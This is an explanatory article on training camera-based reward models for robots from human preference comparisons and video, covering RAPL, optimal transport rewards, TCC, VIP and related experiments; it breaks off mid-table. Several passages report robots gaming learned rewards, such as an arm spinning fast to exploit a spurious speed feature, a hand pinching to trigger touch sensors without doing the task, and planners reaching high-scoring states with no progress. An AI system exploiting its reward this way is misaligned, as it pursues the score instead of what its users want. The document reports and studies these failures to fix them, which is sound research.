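# Learning task-relevant visual representations for robots from human preference feedback

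## How a robot gets a reward from video

Learning visual representations from human preference feedback is meant to make the score a robot computes from its camera images reflect what a particular person wants. People compare videos of robots at work, and engineers use their answers to tune the neural network that turns each image into numbers.

Without such tuning, a robot can learn the wrong behavior. In *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated robot arm had to push two objects across a table to a goal region, and its owner wanted the objects to move together. The arm scored higher when its camera images looked more like videos of the job done well, but the network that compared them captured progress toward the goal and little else. Pushing one object toward the goal alone made the scene look more like the finished job, so the score rose and training reinforced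 that behavior. The arm hardly ever did the task the way its owner wanted, but it succeeded about 70% of the time when the score was based on the owner's actual preferences.

In this experiment, a formula stood in for the owner, so the mistake can be measured. The formula adds the farther object's distance from the goal to the gap between the two objects, then makes the total negative. With both objects 40 cm from the goal and 10 cm apart, the score is −50. If the robot pushes one object to the goal and leaves the other behind, the farther object is still 40 cm away but the gap grows to about 40 cm, so the score drops to about −80, even though the camera shows the job half done. A score that expresses what the person really wants is called the ground-truth reward, and it is known exactly only in simulation.

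### From image to score

A camera frame holds many thousands of pixel values, too many to compare usefully one by one. An encoder is a neural network that turns the frame into a short list of numbers called an embedding. Tian and colleagues used embeddings of 32 numbers. The mapping from images to embeddings is called the representation, and it determines how similar two frames are: the closer their embeddings, the more similar the frames. The simplest reward from video is minus the distance between the embedding of the current frame and that of a picture of the finished job.

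The policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions. In reinforcement learning the robot tries something and receives a reward at each step, and a training algorithm shifts the policy toward whatever brought more reward. The policy that the algorithm is looking for maximizes the expected value of

r(φ(o₀)) + γ r(φ(o₁)) + γ² r(φ(o₂)) + …

where o₀, o₁ and o₂ are successive frames, φ is the encoder, r turns an embedding into a reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A function that has learned from data to score behavior, and that the policy then maximizes, is a reward model.

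Images affect this sum only through φ. If φ gives the same embedding to a scene with the objects together and a scene with them apart, no choice of r can distinguish the two, and more training will not teach the policy to keep the objects together. Giving the policy more accurate observations would not help either. In the pushing experiment, the policy already received the exact position of every object from the simulator, and only the reward depended on images.

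*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) lists four demands on a representation: it should keep everything that matters for the task, drop what does not, require little effort from the person, and be explainable. The first two are in tension. The paper's formula scores a representation higher when a simple linear map can recover the person's own representation from it, and lower for every extra dimension. Penalizing dimensions is a rough way to remove irrelevant detail, because a list of 32 numbers still has ample room for the color of a block, and a shorter list could keep the color and lose the gap between the objects.

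### Learning from comparisons

Most people cannot write their wishes down as a formula, and they give unreliable answers when asked to put a number on a video. Choosing the better of two videos is easier. An ordering of two or more videos from better to worse is a preference ranking. To train on such answers, researchers need some account of how a hidden score produces a choice, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

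P(person prefers B to A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R is the total reward over a whole video. If the reward model currently gives video A a total of 1 and video B a total of 2, the formula puts the probability that the person chooses B at 7.39 / (2.72 + 7.39), or 0.73. If B's total were 4, the probability would be 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 101 and 102 would also give 0.73.

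Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to people's answers. If the person chose B, the adjustment widens the difference a little; if the person chose A, it narrows the difference nearly three times as strongly, because the model had given that answer only a 27% chance. Other quantities can replace R in the formula. Tian and colleagues' method, RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning), uses negative distances between videos.

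A comparison records which video the person liked better, but not why. Suppose the person preferred video B, in which the objects stayed together, the arm moved more slowly and a lamp happened to be on. Any change to the reward model that raises B's total reward above the other video's will fit that answer, even if the change only rewards the lamp being on.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

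A reward model can therefore get nearly every comparison right for the wrong reasons. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated tasks, tested them on new comparisons, and then trained policies to maximize the learned rewards. The reward models took inputs such as positions and speeds directly from the simulator, which ought to be easier than learning from images.

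| Task | Fresh comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher total than the good one, so weak reinforcement learning does not explain the result. In the feeding task, for example, the robot approached the patient's mouth from the front in nearly all the training runs, and the reward model learned to use the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. It therefore scored a spoon behind the patient's head higher than a spoon in the mouth. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, meaning that the learned reward has low error on test comparisons, but a policy that maximizes it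 does badly by the true reward.

A policy can fail in a similar way even when every reward it received was correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills outside its training conditions but pursues a different goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that this can be worse than a plain breakdown, because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can keep collecting penalties, while one that flounders usually scores around zero.

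Reward misidentification is a fault in the reward, while goal misgeneralization is a fault in what the policy learned from a sound reward. A robot whose reward and policy both depend on the camera can have both problems. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that if the reward model has a systematic bias, a better planner only pursues the wrong goal more competently.

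### Three kinds of distractor

A distractor feature is something visible that does not matter to the person. In a harder version of the pushing task, the table holds red, green and blue objects, and the person cares about their shape, not their color. How much damage a distractor can do depends on how it behaved in the training data.

An independent distractor is a feature that varies in training regardless of whether the behavior is good. If colors are random, red appears about as often in preferred videos as in rejected ones, so people's answers don't train the reward model to favor it. But an encoder trained without those answers may still represent color. In that case, if the reference video shows a red bar moving to the goal, the arm may get a higher reward for delivering a red cube than for delivering the green bar its owner wanted.

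In a finite set of videos, irrelevant features are also only approximately independent of the reward. In the reaching task of Tien and colleagues, joint speed had no effect on the true reward, but it was very slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. The reward model therefore gave speed a small positive weight. Because speed can grow very large, the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it as fast as it could. Removing such features from the input improved the reaching robot's performance almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not fix the feeding robot's error, which involved a feature that did affect the true reward.

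A correlated distractor accompanies good behavior throughout training, so rewarding it fits people's preferences almost as well as rewarding the behavior itself. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small test environments for this problem in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In one, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water indicates success. A reward model that rewards still water will agree with comparisons of such runs, but a policy that maximizes this reward can stop anywhere.

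Large robot policies show the same weakness, even though they learn by imitating demonstrations rather than from a reward. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, told three of them to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead went for a can of coke, a task from a different part of their training data. Xing and colleagues also calculate how strong the link between two factors, such as object position and camera angle, must be when the data come in two batches with no scenes in common. On a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (each factor determines the other), it equals 4 / (C + 4), where C is the total variety inside the batches, in bits. If each batch shows one object position from one camera angle, C is 0 and the link is 1. With eight equally common positions and eight equally common angles per batch, C is 12 and the link falls to 0.25. More variety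 inside the batches weakens the link, but removing it requires the batches to overlap.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) states the general rule that more data helps only if it adds the missing variation. A small amount of that variation can help a lot. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

If a distractor first appears after the encoder has been trained, the preference answers did not cover it, so the encoder's placement of an image containing it is largely accidental. If the image is placed near the reference video, the reward rises for no good reason, and a policy still in training will learn to seek out the object. Designers cannot always rule out such features beforehand. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a household robot that has handled only ceramic and metal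 mugs and then encounters a glass one. Whether the material matters depends on whether the user considers the object a mug or a cup.

New objects may do little harm on their own. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark for large robot policies, added objects that shared the target's color or shape, and success mostly stayed around 90%. It then moved the target and put another object in its usual place. Success fell from 97% to 22% for π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, and from 97% to 4% for OpenVLA-OFT. The grippers now touched only the replacement object far more often. On a real arm, π0.5 went from ten successes in ten attempts to none in one task and one in another. The harm came from combining a new object with an old correlation between the target and its usual place. These tests used finished policies that had learned by imitation, so they apply to rewards read from images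 only by analogy.

### What to spend human answers on

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) sorts remedies for spurious correlations into two groups: making the training data more varied and shaping the representation. When the goal is for a robot to follow one person's wishes, both approaches are soon limited by the time it takes to collect that person's feedback. In the hardware experiments in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), collecting 200 preference rankings for a single task took about a day. Yet some preferences can only be learned from the user. A robot that had imitated many different operators often picked up a bag of chips by squeezing the middle, and the demonstrations didn't show that this user wanted the chips whole.

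In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng (2022) propose using human input to learn the representation first and only then the task. They argue that demonstrations teach a robot how to do a job and only indirectly what matters in it, while the features a network learns unaided need not match anything a person cares about. Four views differ on where the information about what matters should come from and what the scarce human answers should be used for.

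One approach learns the representation from video alone. It trains an encoder on recordings of the task without human feedback, so the engineer's choice of training objective determines what information the encoder keeps. RAPL uses all the human feedback to train the encoder, then computes the reward from distances in the learned representation, with no further training. SIRL (Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning) also uses human feedback to train the representation, but it shows people three behaviors and asks which two are most alike rather than which is best. Direct reward learning has no separate representation stage. It trains one network to map images to scores that reproduce people's comparisons, and the network forms a representation in the process.

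Much of the disagreement is about which part of the problem is hard. If the hard part is finding the right features, a network that must learn both the features and the scoring rule from the same few answers is at a disadvantage. But a reward based on distance will go wrong, however well the encoder is tuned, if what people want can't be measured as closeness to a good example.

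## How optimal transport turns distances between frames into a reward

An encoder gives distances between single frames, but people's preferences often concern the whole video. In another simulated task by Tian and colleagues, the robot had to push an object to a goal without entering a forbidden zone. An image of the finished task looks the same whichever route the object took, so closeness to that image can't reflect the preference for avoiding the zone. The reward has to compare the robot's video with a good example from start to finish.

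Optimal transport lets any frame of one video pair with any frame of the other and finds the matching with the smallest total distance. Comparing the frames in order, first with first and second with second, would penalize harmless differences in timing. Suppose an expert wipes a table by moving a sponge between positions 0 and 1, so that five frames show it at 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. A robot that hesitates for one frame and then wipes in the same way produces 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, and four of its five frames differ from the expert's when compared in order. Both videos have three frames at 0 and two at 1, so optimal transport matches them with a total distance of zero. However, it ignores when each frame occurred, which becomes a weakness if the order of events matters.

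### From two videos to a matching

The encoder turns every frame of both videos into an embedding. Each entry C(t, t′) of the cost matrix C is the distance between the embedding of frame t in the robot's video and that of frame t′ in the expert's. Most systems of this kind use the cosine distance, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them.

A tiny example makes the rest easier to follow. Let each embedding be a single number, a position on a line, and let the expert's three frames lie at 0, 1 and 2. For a capable robot that also visits 0, 1 and 2, the cost matrix is:

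| | Expert at 0 | Expert at 1 | Expert at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Robot at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot at 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, explain the matching as a job of moving earth. Each robot frame is a pile of dirt and each expert frame is a hole. If both videos have T frames, every pile holds 1/T of the dirt and every hole has room for 1/T. The mover may split a pile between several holes, but all the dirt must go and every hole must end up full. If μ(t, t′) is the amount that goes from pile t to hole t′, a valid plan satisfies

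Σ_t′ μ(t, t′) = 1/T for every robot frame t

Σ_t μ(t, t′) = 1/T for every expert frame t′

and the best plan, μ*, minimizes the total cost

Σ_t Σ_t′ C(t, t′) μ(t, t′)

Mathematicians call this minimum the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of embeddings.

The capable robot's piles are already at the same positions as the holes, so its cost is 0. An idle robot that stays at 0 has all three piles there, and they have to be moved to the holes at 0, 1 and 2, so its cost is (0 + 1 + 2)/3, or 1.

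Without the rule that every hole must fill up, each frame could go to the nearest expert frame, and the idle robot's total distance would also be zero, because the expert was at 0 once. Dadashi and colleagues tested such a version, with holes of unlimited capacity, on six simulated bodies that had to walk, run or reach. Performance dropped significantly on three.

Finding the exact minimum is slow, and training needs a new matching after every attempt. In practice Tian and colleagues minimize a slightly different quantity:

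Σ_t Σ_t′ C(t, t′) μ(t, t′) − ε H(μ), where H(μ) = −Σ_t Σ_t′ μ(t, t′) log μ(t, t′)

H is the entropy of the plan, which is larger when the plan spreads the dirt more evenly, and ε sets how much the entropy counts. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this version. It starts from a table with the entries exp(−C(t, t′)/ε), scales each row to add up to 1/T, does the same for each column, and repeats the two steps until every row and column adds up to 1/T.

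This blurs the matching slightly. With ε = 0.1, the capable robot's cost is still almost exactly 0, but with ε = 1 it rises to 0.42 because part of each pile goes to the wrong holes. The idle robot's cost is 1 for any ε, so too much smoothing narrows the gap between good and bad behavior.

### From the matching to a reward

Each frame's reward is minus the cost of moving its own pile:

r(o_t) = −Σ_t′ C(t, t′) μ*(t, t′)

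These rewards add up over the video to minus the total cost of the matching. Suppose a third robot visits 0, 1 and 5. Its last pile holds a third of the dirt and lies 3 away from the hole at 2, so the three frames earn 0, 0 and −1. The rewards show that the mistake is in the last frame, which a single score for the whole video would not show.

The idle robot's frames are identical, so several exact plans tie for the lowest cost. One of them gives the frames rewards of 0, −1/3 and −2/3. The entropy term breaks the tie in favor of the even plan, in which every frame gets a reward of −1/3. The capable robot's frame at 0 shows the same image as the idle robot's frames but has a reward of 0. An image's reward therefore depends on the rest of the video, so r is not strictly a function of one embedding.

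So the robot also gets no rewards until the attempt is over. Dadashi and colleagues avoid this delay by immediately matching each new frame to the nearest holes that still have room. This greedy matching can fill a hole that the best matching would leave for a later frame. In their illustration, the greedy matching has a total distance of 7, while the best matching has a total of 5. The greedy total can never be smaller than the best one, so a policy that reduces it also lowers an upper bound on the true distance.

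When there are several expert videos, the robot only has to resemble one of them. After each attempt, Tian and colleagues match the robot's video to each of ten expert videos so that the total distance between matched frames is as small as possible. They then pick the expert video with the smallest total and compute the rewards from that matching. They credit this rule to *Watch and Match* (Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, 2022). If some experts pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a robot that goes left is compared with an expert that went left, so the reward doesn't pull it toward the obstacle in the middle.

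### When the embedding includes color

So far each embedding has contained only the object's position, which is what matters for the task. We now add a second number for the object's color and a weight w that sets how strongly color counts. The distance between two frames is then the difference in position plus w times the difference in color. The capable robot's object differs from the expert's by 3 on the color scale, while the idle robot's object is the same color as the expert's.

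Every entry in the capable robot's cost matrix rises by 3w. Every transport plan moves a total mass of 1, so each plan's cost also rises by 3w, and the minimum cost is now 3w. At w = 1, the capable robot has a cost of 3 and the idle robot a cost of 1, so the idle robot gets the higher reward. The ranking is correct only if 3w is less than 1, so w must be below 1/3.

Better matching cannot fix this, because the color difference is the same for every pair of frames. The encoder determines w, so the encoder has to change, and RAPL uses people's rankings to adjust it.

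More expert videos can help. If one of them showed the same movement with an object of the capable robot's color, the selection rule would pick that video and the transport cost would return to 0. But with ten irrelevant features of two values each, covering every combination would take 1,024 videos.

Dadashi and colleagues faced the problem of weights even without images. Their simulated bodies supplied measurements such as positions and speeds, and the distance divided each measurement by its standard deviation in the expert's demonstrations. Without this division, performance fell significantly on five of the six bodies. But their rule would not solve the problem in the color example, because a color that never changes in the demonstrations has a standard deviation of zero, and dividing by it would make w enormous.

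On real robots, camera position can have the same effect as color in the example. In *See to Touch*, Guzey, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained a four-fingered robot hand to take a bowl off a stack, using rewards computed by matching its video to one human-guided demonstration. The hand succeeded in nine of ten trials. They then moved the camera and trained again with the old demonstration. This changed the embeddings, even though the bowls and the task stayed the same. Success fell to six in ten after a shift of 2 cm, to two in ten after shifts of up to 10 cm, and to one in ten when they moved the camera farther and also turned it. They attribute the drop to rewards that no longer tracked success.

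### Where earlier systems got their encoders

The idea of rewarding a robot for resembling an expert predates the use of optimal transport in robotics. Tian and colleagues trace it to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, and particularly to the work of Abbeel and Ng (2004) and Ziebart and colleagues (2008). These methods search for a reward under which the robot's behavior has the same average features as the expert's. Engineers chose the features by hand, such as the distance from the gripper to an object, so there was no encoder to train.

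Later methods replaced the hand-picked comparison with a second neural network, which learns to distinguish the robot's behavior from the expert's. The robot earns reward when the network classifies its behavior as the expert's. This adversarial approach works with complex inputs, but the reward keeps changing as the second network learns, and training can become unstable. Dadashi and colleagues tried 729 combinations of settings for one such method on a simulated humanoid, and only seven reached an average score above 1,000. A score of 5,000 corresponds to standing, and their own transport reward produced scores above 7,000 from a single demonstration, enough for the humanoid to run.

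Those results used a distance set manually. Images required an encoder, which was trained by temporal cycle-consistency (TCC), a self-supervised method that aligns frames at the same stage of a task across videos. The training data were 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand opening a door, with no record of the actions. With distances between these embeddings as costs, the hand learned to open the door consistently, even though the door's location changed between attempts. But the task required only progress, so the demonstrations did not have to convey a preference about how the door should open.

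*Watch and Match* got its encoder from behavior cloning, which trains a network to reproduce the demonstrator's action from each image. The encoder is the part of the network that processes the image, so it tends to keep information that helps predict actions. Behavior cloning requires a recorded action for every frame. An operator with a joystick supplies these automatically, but an ordinary video of a person doesn't include them. Haldar and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation.

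Their encoder kept learning while the policy trained, which would have made the distances drift, so they computed the reward with a copy of the encoder that they updated only every 20,000 steps. On a real arm, with one demonstration and one hour of practice per task, the system succeeded 90.1% of the time on average across 14 tasks, compared with 36.1% for behavior cloning alone.

The transport reward alone did not produce this gain. In simulation, training the cloned policy on the transport reward worked little better than training from scratch, unless an extra term kept the policy close to the cloned one. The arm also did much worse at putting a peg into the smallest box and at pressing a switch. Haldar and colleagues suggest that success and failure looked nearly the same on camera in these tasks. For example, a peg behind the box looks much like a peg inside it.

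In *Teach a Robot to FISH*, Haldar, Pari and colleagues (2023) again trained the encoder by behavior cloning but froze it before the policy began to practice. With at most a minute of demonstrations and 20 minutes of practice, their system averaged 93% success on nine tasks with three kinds of robot. They also tried replacing the encoder with three others trained on large, general collections of images or video. With the cloned encoder, the robots flipped a bagel in nine of ten trials and picked up a dollar bill in eight of ten. The best results with the other three were three in ten for the bagel and one in ten for the bill.

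Behavior cloning lost this advantage when Guzey and colleagues compared encoders on four tasks with the robot hand. The cloned encoder averaged four successes in ten attempts, slightly fewer than an encoder trained on general photographs, while their own encoder averaged 7.75. They trained it to give similar embeddings to frames close together in time and to predict how the robot's joints moved between those frames. This training required recorded joint positions but not recorded actions.

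Neither comparison isolates the effect of the reward, because the policy also received its images through an encoder, unlike the policy in Tian and colleagues' simulations. Still, the two sets of trials give no reason to expect one training objective to suit every robot and task.

Guzey and colleagues computed the reward from images alone, although their robot hand had touch sensors and the policy used them. When they added touch to the matching, average success over six tasks fell from 73% to 35%. They report that the hand could activate the sensors by pinching its fingers together, without doing the task. They also matched only the last ten frames of each attempt to the final frame of the demonstration, because matching whole videos sometimes paired the beginning of one with the end of the other.

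Researchers are still developing rewards of this type. *FOCUS* (2026) uses optimal transport to imitate from observations, and *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026) uses it to compute rewards online.

RAPL keeps the matching and the per-frame reward from these systems, but Tian and colleagues object to how the encoder is trained. Behavior cloning requires action labels, and they doubt that a reward built on one robot's actions will carry over to a robot with a different physical form (embodiment). TCC doesn't require action labels, but it assumes that the person cares only about progress through the task.

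## The view that video alone can teach the features

For many household jobs, progress is nearly all that people care about. A drawer should end up open and a towel folded, and a recording of someone doing the job shows both the result and the steps toward it. Recordings are also plentiful, while preference rankings are slow to collect. Ego4D contains over 3,500 hours of first-person video from more than 70 places around the world. An encoder that could learn from such recordings which changes count as progress would need no human feedback.

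But nothing in a recording marks what matters, so the case for this view depends on what the training objectives ask for.

### What each objective asks for

In the TCC method that *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (2019) introduced, training sends a frame on a round trip. It starts with frame t of video A and averages the embeddings in video B, giving the most weight to frames that lie close to the starting frame. It then looks for that average among the frames of video A. If the encoder has captured the stage of the task, the trip ends near the frame where it began. With a_k and b_k for the embeddings of frame k in the two videos, and weights that add up to 1:

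b̃ = Σ_k α_k b_k, where α_k is proportional to exp(−‖a_t − b_k‖²)

loss = (t − Σ_k β_k k)², where β_k is proportional to exp(−‖b̃ − a_k‖²)

Suppose both videos have three frames, numbered 0, 1 and 2. If the encoder gives every frame the same embedding, a return trip is equally likely to end at any of them. The average frame number is 1, so a trip from frame 0 has a loss of 1. If the embeddings in both videos lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the loss for that trip falls to 0.20, and at 0, 3 and 6 it is almost zero. To lower the loss, the encoder has to distinguish the stages of the task.

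Time-contrastive learning trains an encoder to give frames close together in time more similar embeddings than frames far apart. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, trained an encoder this way on Ego4D, with two additions. The first lets the encoder learn from text as well as video, by training another network to judge from the embeddings whether the scene has moved toward what a caption describes, such as putting an apple on a plate. The second is a penalty on large embeddings, meant to remove irrelevant detail such as backgrounds.

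A masked autoencoder hides part of an image and learns to fill it in. It can hide as much as 75% of the image (*For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods*, 2023). The encoder processes only the visible patches, and a small second network reconstructs the rest from the encoder's output. *Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control* (2022) brought this method to robot control under the name MVP. Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues then used it on real robots in *Real-World Robot Learning with Masked Visual Pre-training* (2022), with 4.5 million images and a 307-million-parameter encoder.

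*VIP* (Value-Implicit Pre-training; Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to training a reward. It treats the last frame of a clip as the goal and trains the encoder so that a frame's distance from the goal reflects the number of steps left. Because of discounting, each additional step adds less to the distance. With a discount of 0.9, a frame one step from the end should be at a distance of 1, and a frame ten steps from the end at about 6.5. The reward for a step is how much it reduces the distance to a picture of the goal.

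### A reward that carries over to a new body

The best early evidence that TCC can supply a reward is *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021). It introduced X-MAGICAL, a simulated task in which an agent sweeps three pieces of debris across a flat surface into a target zone. The four agents are three sticks of different lengths and a two-armed gripper. The long stick can sweep up all the debris at once. The gripper often has to move the pieces one at a time, and the gripper's demonstrations were on average more than twice as long as the long stick's.

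Each agent supplied 1,000 successful demonstrations. In the main test, Zakka and colleagues trained the encoder on demonstrations from three of the agents and used it to compute the reward for the fourth. The reward was the negative of the scaled squared distance between the current frame's embedding and the average embedding of the demonstrations' last frames. The policy received the positions of the agent and the debris from the simulator, so the encoder could affect the outcome only through the reward.

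For agents that the encoder had never seen, this reward worked significantly better than rewards from a time-contrastive encoder, from a classifier that recognized finished tasks, and from an earlier method of matching different bodies. Some agents learned in fewer attempts than they did with a ground-truth reward given only for success, because XIRL also gives credit for partial progress. With an encoder trained on videos of people, a simulated arm learned to push an object in fewer attempts than with a rival method that requires people to pair human and robot frames by hand. Zakka and colleagues had not yet trained a policy on a real robot.

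The sweeping task suits the method because all the demonstrations succeed and the ground-truth reward is the fraction of debris in the zone at the end, regardless of any preference about how the debris gets there. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) uses human feedback to learn from collections that include failures.

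An encoder trained only on general video is much worse at matching stages of a task between people and robots than one adapted on paired videos of both. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation*, took frames from videos of people and used the encoder R3M to look for the frame at the same stage in a robot's video. R3M found it in 14 of 100 cases. They then adapted R3M on about 64,000 pairs of human and robot videos, with a loss that penalizes matches running backward in time, and it found the right frame in 43.

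### How irrelevant detail survives training

None of these objectives has a term for what a person considers irrelevant. For example, suppose TCC compares two videos in which an object's color stays the same throughout each video but differs between them. Including color in the embedding raises every squared distance between a frame of one video and a frame of the other by the same amount. All the weights shrink by the same factor, which cancels when they are scaled to add up to 1. The same cancellation happens when TCC matches back to the first video, so the loss is identical with and without color.

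TCC therefore doesn't train the encoder either to represent color or to ignore it. XIRL's encoder may already represent color because it starts from a network trained to classify photographs. The color difference doesn't cancel in the reward, so a robot that can choose which of two objects to push can still earn reward by picking the right color.

TCC and time-contrastive learning can both use features other than the object that change over time. If the demonstrator's arm always ends up in the same place, for example, its position indicates the stage of the task as well as the object does. R3M's loss also pushes apart frames from different videos, and an encoder can separate those frames by their wallpaper alone. In masked reconstruction, a wall that fills 80% of the picture supplies about 80% of the hidden patches. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot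 Manipulation*, note that random masking gives no priority to hands, objects or points of contact, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an encoder has kept the information needed for control.

In *DMC-VB*, Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024) measured what information several encoders keep. Their benchmark includes simulated bodies that walk or run while the background, camera angle and body color vary. They froze each encoder and trained two networks on its embeddings, one to reconstruct the image and one to recover the body's true state. An encoder that has discarded distractors should make the image hard to reconstruct and the state easy to recover.

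The two objectives that produced that pattern were behavior cloning and inverse dynamics, which predicts the action that led from one frame to the next. Their encoders dropped both the background objects and the body's color. An ordinary autoencoder allowed the most accurate redrawing but did poorly on the state. DINO, an encoder trained on general images, also did poorly on the state. Policies built on either of these last two encoders were also worse.

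Behavior cloning and inverse dynamics both learn from recorded actions, so this result counts against relying on video alone. But learning from actions doesn't guarantee success, since an objective that predicts the next embedding from the current one and the action recovered the state worst of all. Pretraining on mixed-quality data helped when only 20 expert demonstrations were available, but with plenty of expert data, no form of pretraining beat a network that learned to imitate from scratch. The distractors were synthetic, such as videos of falling objects behind the body, so the ranking may not hold in real kitchens.

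More recently, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) observed in *JEPA-Bisim* that an encoder can lower its prediction error by representing the background and neglecting whatever moves, because things that hardly change are the easiest to predict. They tested DINO-WM, which plans using a fixed general-purpose encoder and a learned predictor. In a simple maze, it failed to reach the goal when only the background changed. They added a second encoder that places two scenes close together if similar changes follow them. This made planning more robust to new backgrounds and moving distractors, with embeddings up to ten times smaller, but the second encoder also learned from recorded actions.

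### Recovering actions from the video

Ordinary video has no record of actions, but it shows hands. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (Sharma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used hand movements as a substitute for robot actions. Its method, CAIP, learns from 32,041 hours of first-person video and 88 hours of robot data. For most of the human video, software estimated the position and orientation of 42 points on the two hands. Training moves an image's embedding closer to that of the hand movement over roughly the next two seconds, and farther from those of other movements. A written instruction helps select the relevant parts of the image. Because a wall does little to help predict where the hands will go next, training puts less pressure on the encoder to represent it.

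Sharma and colleagues tested the encoder on a real robot with two dexterous hands. Across six tasks, policies that used CAIP succeeded 76% of the time on average, compared with 43% for the best alternative, 42% for MVP and 17% for R3M. For three of the tasks, they then changed the scene without retraining the policies, either by putting a red book and a multicolored toy tower in the work area or by altering the lighting.

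| Encoder | Original scene | Two added objects | Extra lamp | Dimmed light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | 81% | 53% | 51% | 43% |
| MVP | 52% | 10% | 6% | 17% |
| Image encoder of Qwen3.5 | 36% | 28% | 22% | 24% |

CAIP had the highest success rate in every condition, but two irrelevant objects still reduced its successes by about a third. The Qwen encoder's success rate fell by a smaller share, but it was much lower to begin with. MVP did worst, which fits the concern about reconstruction, although the encoders also differ in size and training data. Results like these depend on the setting. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) compared encoders in four domains and found that none was best across all of them.

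### Why a good policy encoder can give a poor reward

Sharma and colleagues used the encoder inside a policy, where further layers learn from demonstrations and can give color a weight of zero. A reward computed as a distance has no such layers, so every number in the embedding affects the reward, whether relevant or not.

The two uses may also need different outputs from the encoder. CAIP's policy received a separate embedding for each patch of the image, whereas a distance reward usually compares one embedding per frame. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) averaged the patch embeddings of each camera view and retrained the policy. With the general-purpose encoder DINOv2, success fell from 32% to 10%. The single embedding that a reward compares may therefore lack details that a policy can use.

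Ma and colleagues tested encoders as rewards in 12 simulated kitchen tasks, each seen from three camera angles. The only reward was the encoder's measure of distance to a goal picture. A planner tried sequences of actions in the simulator and favored those with high reward. With VIP, it succeeded in about 30% of cases when the arm started near the object, and in 44% when it could try more sequences. With R3M or an encoder trained to classify photographs, trying more sequences often made the results worse, because the planner found states that scored well without any progress on the task. Yet Nair and colleagues had found that R3M worked well as an encoder for policies, with success rates more than 10% higher than those of earlier general-purpose encoders.

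A test on a real robot arm separates the two uses more clearly. With about 20 demonstrations per task, Ma and colleagues compared plain behavior cloning with a version that gives more weight to actions that earn more reward. Both use the same encoder in the policy, so any difference comes from the reward. VIP's reward raised success at folding a towel from 20% to 90%, and at placing a toy melon from 10% to 60%. R3M's reward left both tasks at zero, although it helped with closing a drawer and pushing a bottle. The amount of video also mattered, since the robot never succeeded with a VIP encoder trained only on the 20 demonstrations.

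### Rewarding the motion of objects

VIP's reward still depends on time, which is an imperfect measure of progress. Wang and colleagues point out that a pause adds time without advancing the task, and that recovering from a mistake may require undoing earlier steps. If a cook answers the phone halfway through a recipe, every frame before the call appears farther from the finished dish than it was.

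Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, replace time with the motion of objects. They gather first-person videos of a task, such as opening a microwave, and use existing software to find the relevant objects and track points on them. A network learns to predict where the points will move in the next frame. When the robot tries the task, each point earns reward according to how well its actual direction of motion agrees with the prediction:

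r_t = Σ max(cos(predicted motion, observed motion), 0)

Each tracked point adds 1 to the sum if it moves exactly as predicted, 0.5 if it moves at 60° to the predicted direction, and 0 if the angle is 90° or more. The color of the microwave doesn't appear in the formula, although it could still affect the tracking or the prediction.

The robot started with a policy trained on ten demonstrations, then practiced for 100 attempts, which took an hour to an hour and a half. The experiment was repeated three times with each reward.

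| Task | Before practice | After practice with VIP's reward | After practice with the motion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave | 45% | 23% | 77% |
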